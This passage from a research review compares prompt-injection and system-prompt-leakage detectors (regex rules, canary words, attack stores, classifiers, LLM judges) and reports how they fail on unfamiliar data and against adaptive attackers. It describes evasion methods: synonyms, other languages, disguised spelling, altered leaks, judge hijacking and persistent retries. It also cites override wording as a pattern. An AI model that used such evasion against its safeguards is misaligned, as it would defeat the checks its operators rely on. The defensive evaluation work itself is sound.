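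The minimum of 30 messages is a serious restriction for a business like the furniture shop. Conversations in the three collections that Nayan and colleagues used average between 4 and 12 turns. In sessions that short, only AdvGuard's first classifier applies. It caught only 69 per cent of attacks in the conversational tests, compared with 95 to 99.7 per cent in five other tests that used hand-written and model-written attacks.

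The protected models were GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, all small or old by current standards. This matters more for the leakage scores than for AdvGuard's verdicts, which don't depend on the protected model. A current model might refuse more of the queries that get through AdvGuard, or it might give a capable attacker more useful replies to learn from.

Every prompt in the evaluation was in English, so the results don't cover the attacks in other languages that often succeeded in the OpenRouter audit. Nayan and colleagues also excluded attackers who split an extraction among several accounts.

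## How do model-based detectors compare with rule-based filters on known attacks?

On known attacks, trained classifiers and capable LLM judges usually catch far more than rule-based filters. But rule-based filters are usually fast and seldom flag ordinary messages, and a person can check the reason for every alarm. Their recall depends mostly on whether attackers use the wording the developer anticipated. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested one set of rules on several public collections. The rules caught 98 per cent of the attacks in one collection and under 2 per cent in another.

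### Rules for the user's message

A regular expression is a pattern that describes many similar strings. For example, one pattern could match any message that contains "ignore" or "forget", then up to three other words, then "instructions". Vigil, an open-source detection tool, stores such patterns in YARA, a format that security analysts also use to describe malware. Its rules cover orders to disregard earlier instructions, text that imitates chat markup, and several other known attacks. Vigil flags any message that matches a rule. Rebuff, a similar tool, scores how closely a message matches stored phrases, so it can tolerate some differences in spelling.

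These filters flag every message that fits a pattern, whatever its purpose. The example pattern would flag a customer of the furniture shop who asks whether to ignore the assembly instructions. Attacks get through if they use an unlisted synonym or a language the developer did not cover. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026), a study of injections against models that rate search results, concludes that keyword lists for every language would be impractical to build and maintain. In the same study, language models could find injected instructions regardless of the language, although they sometimes removed legitimate text when there was no clear injection.

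### Rules for the reply

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) compares a canary word to a stack canary, an older device in software security. A stack canary is a value in memory that a program never changes when it runs correctly, so a change to it reveals an attack. Similarly, a canary word is a random string in the system prompt that no honest answer needs to contain, so its appearance in an answer suggests a leak.

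Vigil generates a new string for every conversation, puts it at the start of the system prompt and searches each reply for it. This should cause very few false alarms, but it only catches leaks in which the model copies the string unchanged.

A filter can also compare the reply with the system prompt. A common version blocks any reply that shares five consecutive words with the prompt. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), this filter reduced the success rate to 0 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an attack that relied on exact copying. It failed when the attacker got the model to alter the text it disclosed. More capable models were more vulnerable to this because they were better at following such requests.

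In one comparison in *PSM* (2025), the same filter cut leakage from 59 to 3 per cent under ordinary extraction queries, but only from 59 to 48 per cent under multilingual ones.

A filter that matches five words can also block correct answers. The shop's system prompt explains the returns policy, which the assistant should give customers. A reply that repeats five words of the policy would trigger the filter, so the developer would have to compare replies only with the confidential parts of the prompt.

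### Looking up stored attacks

Vigil and Rebuff also compare each message with a store of known attacks. An embedding model, which turns text into a vector that represents its meaning, converts every stored attack in advance. It then converts the new message, and the program looks for the closest stored vectors. Closeness is usually the cosine similarity of the two vectors a and b:

similarity = a·b ÷ (|a| × |b|)

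The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The tool raises an alarm if the similarity to any stored attack exceeds a threshold.

This method falls between rules and models. The embedding model has learned which words have similar meanings, so the lookup can recognise a reworded attack that a fixed pattern would miss. But it has not learned what makes a text an attack, and can only measure how close a message is to the stored examples. However, a developer can cover a new attack by adding one example, without training. Both tools can add detected attacks automatically, although Gakh and Bahsi advise manually checking a message that only a classifier has flagged before adding it.

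### A test on 11,000 leakage attempts

Gakh and Bahsi compared most of these techniques on the same data, but did not test a filter that matches replies against the system prompt. They attacked their document assistant, which ran on GPT-3.5, and kept only the attempts that made it disclose its system prompt. Their test set contained 1,000 successful attempts in each of 11 classes, plus 1,000 benign prompts. They ran it through LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff, and adjusted several thresholds using the same data, which makes the results at those thresholds somewhat optimistic.

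| Technique | Recall | False positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| YARA rules (Vigil) | 24.8% | 0% |
| Phrase search (Rebuff) | 33% | 0% |
| Canary word as supplied (Vigil and Rebuff) | 0–1% | – |
| Canary word with added instructions (Rebuff) | 72% | at least 0.6% |
| Attack store (Vigil) | 85.9% | 1.0% |
| Attack store (Rebuff) | 87.5% | 0.7% |
| Attack store with disguised attacks added (Rebuff) | 93.0% | 0.6% |
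| Trained classifier (LLM Guard) | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Trained classifier, threshold 0.98 (Vigil) | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| Trained classifier, threshold 0.999 (Vigil) | 96.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge (Rebuff) | 91.4% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge (Rebuff) | 86.8% | 2.1% |

The recall of 72 per cent is the average over the 11 classes. Vigil raised no false alarms, and a YARA match alone would have triggered one, so the false-positive rate for the YARA rules must also have been zero.

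Gakh and Bahsi expected the YARA rules to catch 27.3 per cent of the attempts, because three of the 11 classes contain an order to disregard earlier instructions in normal spelling. The rules missed about one in eleven of those attempts because some of the orders used a verb that was not on the list. Rebuff's phrase search had the same gap. It found some orders in disguised spelling, but seven of the classes contain such an order, so its recall of 33 per cent means it caught at most about half of those attempts. It was also much slower than the YARA scan.

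The attack store caught every attempt in the two classes that combined an override order with no padding or disguised spelling. For attacks that used disguised spelling alone, recall was 56 per cent in Vigil and 72 per cent in Rebuff. Gakh and Bahsi then added disguised attacks to Rebuff's store, and recall on that class rose to 99.7 per cent. They conclude that a store mainly detects the classes it contains. But the original store, which held override orders and jailbreaks, also caught 86 to 91 per cent of plain requests for the system prompt, so it generalised to some related attacks.

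LLM Guard and Vigil both use Protect AI's classifier. Their results differ mainly because LLM Guard fixes the threshold at 0.92, while Vigil lets the developer change it. Raising the threshold from 0.92 to 0.999 cut false positives to about a ninth of their earlier number and lowered recall by only three percentage points.

Vigil also has a check that compares the user's message with the reply, on the assumption that a hijacked reply will differ more from the message. It was useless here because the scores for benign prompts covered the whole range. The assumption also suits leakage poorly, since a reply that recites the system prompt is what the attacker's message asked for.

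### Why the canary words failed

The attacks disclosed the system prompt, but the replies almost never contained the canary word. Moving it from the start of the prompt to between two sentences helped very little. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model did not treat a random string as part of its instructions, and that it treated the symbols around Vigil's canary word as comment markers. A canary word must be irrelevant to the application's work to stay out of normal replies, but this irrelevance can also lead the model to omit it when leaking the prompt.

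Gakh and Bahsi then added a line to the system prompt telling the model that the string was a secret, to be included only if someone asked for its instructions. Recall rose, ranging from 41 per cent for plain requests to 94 per cent for a combination of two techniques.

This version no longer works like a stack canary, because it relies on the model to follow an instruction about when to disclose the string. It also seems to cause a few false alarms. Rebuff's four checks together flagged 34 of the 1,000 benign prompts. The judge flagged 21, the attack store seven and the phrase search none, so the canary word must account for at least six.

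### Why the judges made mistakes

GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged half of the benign prompts, probably because it did not recognize the term "prompt injection". Some attacks also worked on GPT-3.5. Instead of a score, it returned the phrase of agreement that the attacker had demanded, or disclosed its judging instructions. Gakh and Bahsi counted these replies as alarms.

GPT-4o resisted those attacks and made far fewer false alarms. It mostly missed the simplest attempts, such as plain requests, and was better at catching combinations of several techniques. At Rebuff's default threshold of 0.9, it produced no false positives, but its recall was only 63.8 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.752, as Gakh and Bahsi did, raised recall to 86.8 per cent.

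Gakh and Bahsi also found that Rebuff inserts the user's text into a prompt template without cleaning it, so the input can confuse the judge about which text it should assess. Using a better model, GPT-4o, did not fix this weakness. They recommend removing anything from the input that the judge could mistake for part of the template, and they reported the problem to Rebuff's developers.

### Combining the checks

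Each tool has a policy that turns the verdicts of its checks into one decision. Gakh and Bahsi also designed their own policy using checks from Vigil and Rebuff.

| Tool | When it raises an alarm | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LLM Guard | The classifier detects an attack | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Vigil | The YARA rules or the canary word detect one, or the classifier and the attack store both do | 83.8% | 0% |
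| Rebuff | The phrase search, attack store, canary word or judge detects one | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Gakh and Bahsi's combination | The YARA rules, attack store or canary word detect one, or the classifier and the judge both do | 98.1% | 1.6% |

Rebuff's row assumes that its developers have added the canary instructions and made the tool treat unreadable replies from the judge as alarms. Rebuff would do worse without these changes.

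Vigil's policy avoids false alarms but wastes most of the classifier's ability to recognise new attacks, because it also requires a match in the attack store. Gakh and Bahsi's policy lets a match in the store raise an alarm alone, because such matches are rarely wrong, and pairs the classifier with the judge, since either can detect new attacks.

The combined detector beats both Vigil and Rebuff on F1, but it is barely better than a single classifier with a well-chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.999, Vigil's classifier alone caught 96.8 per cent of attacks with 1.4 per cent false positives, and it needs neither GPT-4o nor a change to the system prompt.

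With so few benign prompts in the test, F1 would rank LLM Guard first despite its many false alarms. Gakh and Bahsi therefore preferred a version that gives more weight to precision:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

With β set to 1/11, the score depends almost entirely on precision. Any detector has high precision on a test with so many attacks, so the four policies all score between 0.989 and 0.998. The false-positive rates show the differences between them much more clearly.

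The study covers one application with one system prompt, and its attacks are variations on a few handwritten techniques. The 1,000 benign prompts are also too few to establish a very low false-positive rate, because a detector that flags none of them could still have a true rate of about 0.3 per cent.

When Gakh and Bahsi sent the same attacks to newer models, only about 2 per cent worked on GPT-4o and 19 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both are now old too. The results therefore show how well the detectors catch well-known attacks, most of which a newer model would resist without a detector.

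### Newer comparisons

Two 2026 papers also tested rules and models on the same texts. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) used 524 texts in four languages, 248 of them attacks. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) used 659 generated pairs of a user's question and a retrieved passage, with the attacks hidden in the passages.

| Test | Detector | Recall | False positives |
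|---|---|---:|---:|
| Corll | 75 regular expressions | 14.1% | near 0% |
| Corll | Linear classifier | 96.0% | 11.2% |
| Corll | Prompt Guard 2, small version | 44.4% | 5.1% |
| Rai | Regular expressions | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Rai | Protect AI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Rai | Prompt Guard 1 | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Rai | Small language model, prompted only | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| Rai | Same model after fine-tuning | 99.4% | 2.6% |

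Corll's linear classifier resembles a long list of rules learned from examples. It breaks a text into fragments of three to five characters, adds up a learned weight for each fragment, and flags the text if the total is above zero. This takes under a millisecond, compared with a median of 49 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2. Matching fragments also catches some disguised spellings that a search for whole words would miss.

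The linear classifier had an advantage because Corll trained it on 5,000 examples from the same kinds of sources as the test, but used Prompt Guard 2 as released. The classifier also relied heavily on wording. It wrongly flagged 51.9 per cent of 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quoted attacks, compared with 21.3 per cent for Prompt Guard 2.

Corll's figures for the regular expressions do not quite match the stated test set. A recall of 14.1 per cent would mean 35 correct alarms, and a single false alarm would then lower precision to 97.2 per cent, whereas Corll reports 99.2 per cent. The figures may come from a different version of the data, but the gap in recall is too large for this to change the conclusion.

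Shire and Kim found an even larger gap. Their rules covered orders to override instructions, requests for the system prompt, role-play and encoded text, but caught only 3.5 per cent of attacks, while Protect AI's classifier caught 85.8 per cent. The rules raised no false alarms on the standard test but flagged 22.9 per cent of a separate set of harmless texts about security, slightly more than Protect AI's classifier did. A low false-alarm rate on ordinary messages is therefore not enough to make rules a safe choice for a software help desk.

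In Rai's test, the rules caught far more attacks than Protect AI's classifier but also raised more false alarms. Rai built 120 pairs of passages that shared a sentence, which was harmless in one passage and an attack in the other. For example, an instruction to delete earlier output is normal in a manual for disk software but not in a news article. The rules labelled both passages correctly in 17.5 per cent of pairs, Protect AI's classifier in 54.2 per cent and the fine-tuned model in 75 per cent. A rule that looks only for the shared sentence gives both passages the same label, so it always mislabels one of them.

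The fine-tuned model would probably score lower in general use, because its training and test data came from the same generator. Before fine-tuning, the model, which has about 0.5 billion parameters, labelled most inputs as safe. The smallest judge tested with PromptArmor was similarly unreliable. The fine-tuned model is also slower than a rule or a small classifier, taking about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for a single request.

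### What prompt-shield's rules caught

Munirathinam developed the open-source tool prompt-shield, and results from it show why recall for rules varies so much between tests. The paper includes no new comparison with rival detectors, so it provides evidence about the limits of rules but does not rank detectors.

With its trained classifier turned off, prompt-shield caught 978 of 1,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a collection of malicious emails, most of which contain explicit override orders. The same rules caught one of 60 attacks in a collection from the company deepset, where most attacks are paraphrased. They wrongly flagged none of deepset's 56 benign texts and three of NotInject's 339. However, they flagged 56 of 176 harmless tasks for AI agents in another collection, because the tasks often combined action verbs with administrative terms.

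Munirathinam then tested the rules on 8,276 attacks from three outside benchmarks not used to design the rules. The rules caught 63 per cent overall, but results varied widely by type of attack. On average, they caught about 92 per cent of explicit overrides and 99 per cent of attempts to extract data, which often contain a suspicious address or account identifier. They caught an average of about 37 per cent of subtle indirect injections, which look like legitimate requests and contain no override wording.

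To catch paraphrased attacks without a trained model, Munirathinam adapted a method biologists use to find similar stretches in genetic or protein sequences. The adapted method compares a message with 187 stored attack phrases and allows for substituted or inserted words. An exact match adds three points, a listed synonym adds two, and an unrelated or extra word subtracts one. An exact copy of a four-word phrase therefore scores 12 points, while a version with two words replaced by listed synonyms and one extra word inserted scores nine.

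Counting synonyms as matches raised the number of attacks caught in the deepset collection from one to 14, still under a quarter of the total. It also raised the false-positive rate on NotInject from 0.9 to 3.8 per cent, because a harmless request to see some instructions can then match a stored phrase.

Another check looks for changes in writing style, since an indirect injection adds a second author to a document. It compares neighbouring 50-token passages on nine features, including sentence length and the share of capital letters. On generated documents with injections written in a conspicuous style, adding this check raised the number caught from 24 to all 30. On a second set, where the injections matched the tone of ordinary business documents, the style check alone caught none of 30.

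The rules, phrase comparison and style check together caught 22 of those 30 attacks and wrongly flagged two of 20 clean documents. They caught all the attempts to extract data, change the assistant's role or misuse its tools, but only one of six attempts to obtain the system prompt.

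## Do detection scores hold on attacks and data the detector has not seen?

Often they do not. Trained detectors that score almost perfectly on texts from the same sources as their training data tend to do worse on texts from elsewhere, sometimes much worse. Different detectors fail on different data, so their ranking changes from test to test. The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the detector, so the lower scores come from unfamiliar data alone.

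### Why a random split flatters a detector

Developers usually test a classifier by shuffling a collection of labelled texts, training on most of them and testing on the rest. The test texts are new to the classifier, but they share sources, templates and topics with the training texts. If all the benign texts are office emails and all the attacks are role-play stories, a classifier can score almost perfectly just by recognising emails, without learning anything about attacks.

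Reworded texts make the problem worse, because a random split can put one version of a text in the training data and another in the test data. Shire and Kim, whose benign texts were all paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini, kept every version of a text on the same side of the split. This keeps near-copies of training texts out of the test data, but the training and test data still share sources.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing also keeps the training and test sources separate. Suppose the furniture shop has three datasets: ordinary customer messages, a public collection of override attacks, and product reviews, half of which contain planted instructions. The developer trains three classifiers, each on two of the datasets, and tests each one on the dataset it wasn't trained on.

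| Training data | Test data | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Override attacks, reviews | Customer messages | False-positive rate |
| Customer messages, reviews | Override attacks | Recall |
| Customer messages, override attacks | Reviews | Both |

The classifier tested on reviews was trained without any reviews or instructions hidden in them. If its recall is 60 per cent, compared with 98 per cent on a random split, the lower figure better indicates how it would handle a kind of document the shop has not yet collected. AdvGuard's developers ran a similar test, leaving out one attack source at a time.

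### The drop across 18 datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, February 2026, since revised) applied this method to 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47 per cent of them malicious. The attacks include jailbreaks, requests for harmful content, indirect injections and attempts to extract a password from a system prompt. Fomin merged two datasets that used the same system prompt, which left 17 rounds of testing.

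The detectors were activation probes like PIShield, and most of the tests used the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AUROC fell from 0.996 with random splits to 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which the probe is tested on a dataset excluded from its training. The chance that a random benign text scores higher than a random attack therefore rose from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. For probes on three other models, AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

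Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe trained on the same source with one that was not.

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mosscap | Password extraction attempts | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
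| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | Attacks and benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Enron contains only benign emails, so the accuracy lost there reflects a rise in the probe's false-positive rate, from 0.8 to 17.4 per cent. The loss on Mosscap, which contains only attacks, comes entirely from missed attacks. The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and deepset's own test set has only 116 texts, so the small gap between its two accuracy scores means little.

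Random-split scores also did not show which attacks a probe would miss. When Fomin left InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool results, out of training, the probe on Llama caught 98.9 per cent of its attacks, but the probe on a small Qwen model caught none. The Qwen probe's AUROC in the random-split test was 0.998.

### Shortcut features

Fomin looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's internal state as many separate features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. A classifier trained on these features gives each one a weight. Fomin retrained it with each dataset left out in turn and calculated each feature's retention:

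retention = the lowest value, across all the datasets, of (weight without the dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

A feature that is useful across all the datasets has a retention near 1. If a feature's weight falls from 2 to 0.06 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.03. One real feature with a retention of 0.03 looked like a good sign of an attack because it was much more active on attacks than on benign texts, but nearly all its weight depended on the Jayavibhav dataset.

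Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Shortcuts made up 28 per cent of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 44 per cent on Gemma 3 27B. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the figure for Llama would be 14 per cent with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56 per cent with a cut-off of 0.7.

These 14 shortcuts do not explain the whole drop. Removing them all changed the average AUROC by only 0.001, because other features carried much the same information. Texts contain many clues to their source, and a separate classifier could identify a text's dataset with 96.6 per cent accuracy. These clues also overlap with the signs of an attack. When Fomin erased the strongest clues from Llama's internal state, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on a set of email attacks but fell by 34 on InjecAgent. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

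Wang, Wei and colleagues similarly concluded in *False Sense of Security* that probes for detecting malicious requests had learned instructional patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

### Ready-made detectors on indirect attacks

Fomin also ran three detectors without retraining them. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3 per cent of indirect injections, with a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent. LlamaGuard, Meta's language model for screening harmful content, caught 27.4 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 3.0 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B, prompted as a judge, caught 7.1 per cent, with a false-positive rate of 4.4 per cent. Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaGuard could not process InjecAgent because their input formats have no place for tool descriptions. The judge caught 21.5 per cent of the InjecAgent attacks.

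The low figures have different causes. LlamaGuard checks for harmful content, which an indirect injection may not contain. The judge's result depended heavily on its prompt. In a smaller test, the basic prompt caught 11 per cent of indirect injections, and adding three worked examples raised the detection rate to 46 per cent, with 3.5 per cent false positives. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised the detection rate to 93 per cent, but the judge then flagged 91 per cent of the benign emails in one dataset. The 7 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about judges in general, especially those that use a much stronger model.

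Fomin's own probe caught 66.7 per cent of indirect injections on datasets left out of its training, but had a false-positive rate of 6.8 per cent. When held to Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, the probe caught only 20.5 per cent, fewer than Prompt Guard 2 did. The study is better evidence that scores fall on unfamiliar data than that probes work best on such data.

### When the test resembles the training data

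Developers who download a detector often cannot tell which data it has not seen. Liu (2026) examined this problem in *Passing the Test You Trained On* with 15 downloadable detectors, including PIGuard, Protect AI's classifiers and both generations of Prompt Guard. Liu also tested two judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which received the user's request and each tool result.

Liu got benign tool results by running the correct tool calls that AgentDojo supplies for each task, without a language model or an attack. Liu then planted injections, repeated the calls and labelled every result that changed as an attack. Liu used the same procedure for τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, putting attacks from InjecAgent into product names, which a marketplace seller might control. The third test, BIPIA, contains instructions hidden in emails, tables and answers to programming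 questions.

The table shows recall with each detector's threshold set to give 1 per cent false positives on that test. The false-positive column instead uses the default threshold on AgentDojo results with no attack present.

| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
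| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard leads on BIPIA because it was trained on inputs from that benchmark. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. Liu had tested PIGuard only on attacks from the other half, none of which appeared in the training data. But the attacks in both halves came from the same process, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of document, so the test inputs still resembled the training data.

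Having seen an attack's wording in training did not help PIGuard detect it inside tool results. Its training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of the tool results containing those attacks and 55.8 per cent of those containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on documents and tool results with planted instructions. That detector scored highest on both agent tests, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the sources checked.

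Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form, regardless of which attacks they contain. The comparison within PIGuard supports this, although it covers only nine new attacks. The wider claim has less support, because only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough to audit, and the search could find only word-for-word copies.

The judges beat most of the older classifiers on the agent tests but not the best new ones. The Llama judge's training data ends before AgentDojo was released, so memorisation cannot explain its result there. Both judges did badly on BIPIA, partly because Liu's prompt asked whether the text tried to make the assistant do an action or task the user had not requested. The Qwen judge caught 61 per cent of one kind of code attack and 69 per cent of another, but only 1 per cent of attacks that changed how the assistant answered, for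 example by reversing its text. Both judges are also small models, whereas PromptArmor used GPT-4.1 as the judge and missed almost none of the AgentDojo attacks in its developers' tests.

The AgentDojo recall figures are imprecise because the test has only 195 distinct benign results, each counted three times because Liu used three attack templates. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, a detector can flag only one or two of them, so a single benign result with a high score can raise the threshold and lower recall. The Llama judge's recall of 55.3 per cent therefore has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 75 per cent.

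### False alarms on documentation and tool results

Liu found that rankings by false-positive rate were more consistent between AgentDojo and τ-bench than rankings by recall. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.67 for false positives and 0.28 for recall. A developer can therefore learn something about false alarms in one agent from tests on another.

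False-positive rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to those on tool results. Protect AI's classifier flagged 1.2 per cent of business emails, but 30.1 per cent of AgentDojo's benign tool results and 66.9 per cent of τ-bench's. PIGuard gave the maximum score, 1.00, to a tool result confirming that a password had been updated. Even with no attack present, PIGuard would have interrupted about 60 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks at its default threshold, and Protect AI's classifier about 69 per cent at its own.

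Formatting causes some of these alarms. PIGuard flagged 24.6 per cent of passages from README files, the introductory documentation of software projects, but only 5.6 per cent after Liu removed tables, badges, links and other markup. Two other detectors flagged every README passage, and Liu excluded them from the comparison as unusable.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

Liu chose the 1 per cent thresholds using the test data, which favours the detectors. In a working application, developers have to set the threshold before unfamiliar data arrives. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, May 2026) tested how detectors perform under that condition.

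They trained several detectors on 694 texts from three public datasets, then chose each detector's threshold using 149 other texts from the same sources and kept it fixed. The lexical detector weighs single words and pairs of words. The semantic detector applies logistic regression to a text's embedding. The structural method adds up points for explicit signs of an attack, such as an order to override rules or text that imitates a system message. The table shows this method combined with lexical features. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are transformers fine-tuned like the classifiers described earlier.

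The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign texts. Each score is a mean over three random splits of the training sources.

| Detector | Familiar sources | Harmful requests and everyday tasks | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexical | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Lexical and structural | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Semantic | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
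| RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The lexical detector had the lowest score on familiar sources but the highest on the test that used NotInject's harmless sentences. Akinrele and Gowda attribute this to distinctive wording in that test's attacks. Since the attacks and the harmless sentences came from different datasets, the detector may also have been telling the datasets apart. Adding features for explicit override language lowered its score from 0.81 to 0.62, probably because NotInject's harmless sentences contain trigger words.

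The fixed threshold caused much of the drop in performance on Qualifire. RoBERTa ranked attacks above benign texts more reliably than the lexical detector, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.74, but its macro-F1 was lower because the threshold was poorly placed for the new data. The sample used to set the thresholds had only 41 benign texts, so a larger one might have given better results.

Released detectors and judges have the same problem. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set each detector's threshold to flag 1 per cent of the benign texts in the deepset collection, then applied it unchanged to other data. Across three classifiers, recall ranged from 3 to 99 per cent, and the false positive rate reached 46 per cent. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 99 per cent of jailbreaks but only 31 per cent of attacks in which a document hid an instruction to encode, translate or otherwise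 transform the model's output. It also flagged 14.5 per cent of clean documents.

A Qwen2.5-7B judge caught 19.5 per cent of those hidden instructions, although its AUROC on them was 0.909. It flagged only 0.1 per cent of the clean documents, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks with few added false positives.

Biswas emphasises that the detectors gave missed attacks scores close to zero, which would suggest high confidence that the texts were safe. For the three classifiers, these low scores follow almost automatically from the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028, because an attack was missed only if it scored below the classifier's threshold.

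Even retraining the same model can change the best threshold. Shire and Kim trained one DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random starting conditions, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. F1 on familiar data barely changed, so it did not reveal this variation.

### What a published figure tells a developer

A published accuracy figure measures how well a detector separated a specific set of attacks from a specific set of benign texts at one threshold. It can show that the method works on that kind of data, but it doesn't predict recall or the false-positive rate on other data. It is also not a fair basis for ranking two detectors if one of them trained on data similar to the test set.

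Some detectors transfer well. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports strong results for a detector trained on four kinds of application, including shopping and coding, and tested on four others, including messaging and social media. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector trained on Enron emails that reached an AUROC of at least 0.9996 on other collections, including Wikipedia. But that result is for texts cut to 100 words, and the threshold had to be adjusted for longer documents. The test also varied the documents around the attacks, and handling new documents is easier than detecting a new kind of attack. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* tests for new kinds of attack by withholding whole attack types from training.

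The furniture shop can measure false alarms by running a detector on a month of its own messages, reviews and tool results and checking the alarms by hand. It could then set the threshold from the results. Recall is harder to measure because the shop has few attacks to test with. It could plant published attacks in copies of its product reviews, much as Liu did with product names, and check whether the detector's developer had trained on them. The resulting recall figure would apply to the shop's own documents, but only to the kinds of attack it had planted.

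## How well do detectors hold up when the attacker adapts?

Detectors do much worse against an adaptive attacker, who revises each attempt in response to the defence. In one test of four trained classifiers, attackers eventually succeeded in 71 to 94 per cent of the scenarios they tried. The classifiers slowed attacks but rarely stopped a persistent attacker. Most of the encouraging results come from the detectors' own developers.

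### Knowledge and attempts

An adaptive attacker's strength depends on what the attacker can learn about the defence and how many attempts the attacker can make.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker access. At the highest, the attacker knows the model's parameters and internal state, and can calculate how a change to the text would affect the result. At the middle level, the attacker can submit texts and read the model's scores. At the lowest, the attacker sees only the final output, such as a reply or a bare verdict. Knowing how a defence works also helps the attacker at any level.

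A customer who tries to extract the furniture shop's discount rule normally has only the lowest level of access. But if the shop uses Prompt Guard or PIGuard, the customer can download the same classifier and see how it scores each attack before sending one to the shop. A rival who plants instructions in a review can also get feedback by posing as a customer and asking the assistant about the bench.

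An attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can still get past a detector by trying many times. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier gives the same text the same score every time, but an attacker who learns from each failure can improve the odds.

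*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that a short test can make a defence look stronger than it is. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round to extract secrets from a system prompt. One defence placed security rules at the start and end of the prompt. After 25 rounds, the worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. By round 277, the worst leak scored 0.95.

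Nasr and colleagues assume that attackers have plenty of computing power, so they do not count a defence as secure if a day of computing on a cluster can defeat it. That standard is sensible for an agent with access to a company's email. Few people would spend that much for a 15 per cent discount on a bench, so a detector that only makes attacks more expensive may still be useful to the shop.

### Why static tests fall short

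A static test uses existing attacks, which were often written to fool older models and may resemble the detector's training data. Handling familiar cases well is valuable in most uses of machine learning, but an attacker can deliberately look for unfamiliar ones. Nasr and colleagues therefore think near-perfect static scores give a false sense of security.

Most tests have nevertheless been static. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight existing prompt injection benchmarks, including AgentDojo, InjecAgent and BIPIA, and found that all of them used static attacks.

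Adaptive tests are most informative when the attack succeeds, because this shows that the defence can be broken. A failed attack may mean only that the attacker was too weak.

### Twelve defences under attack

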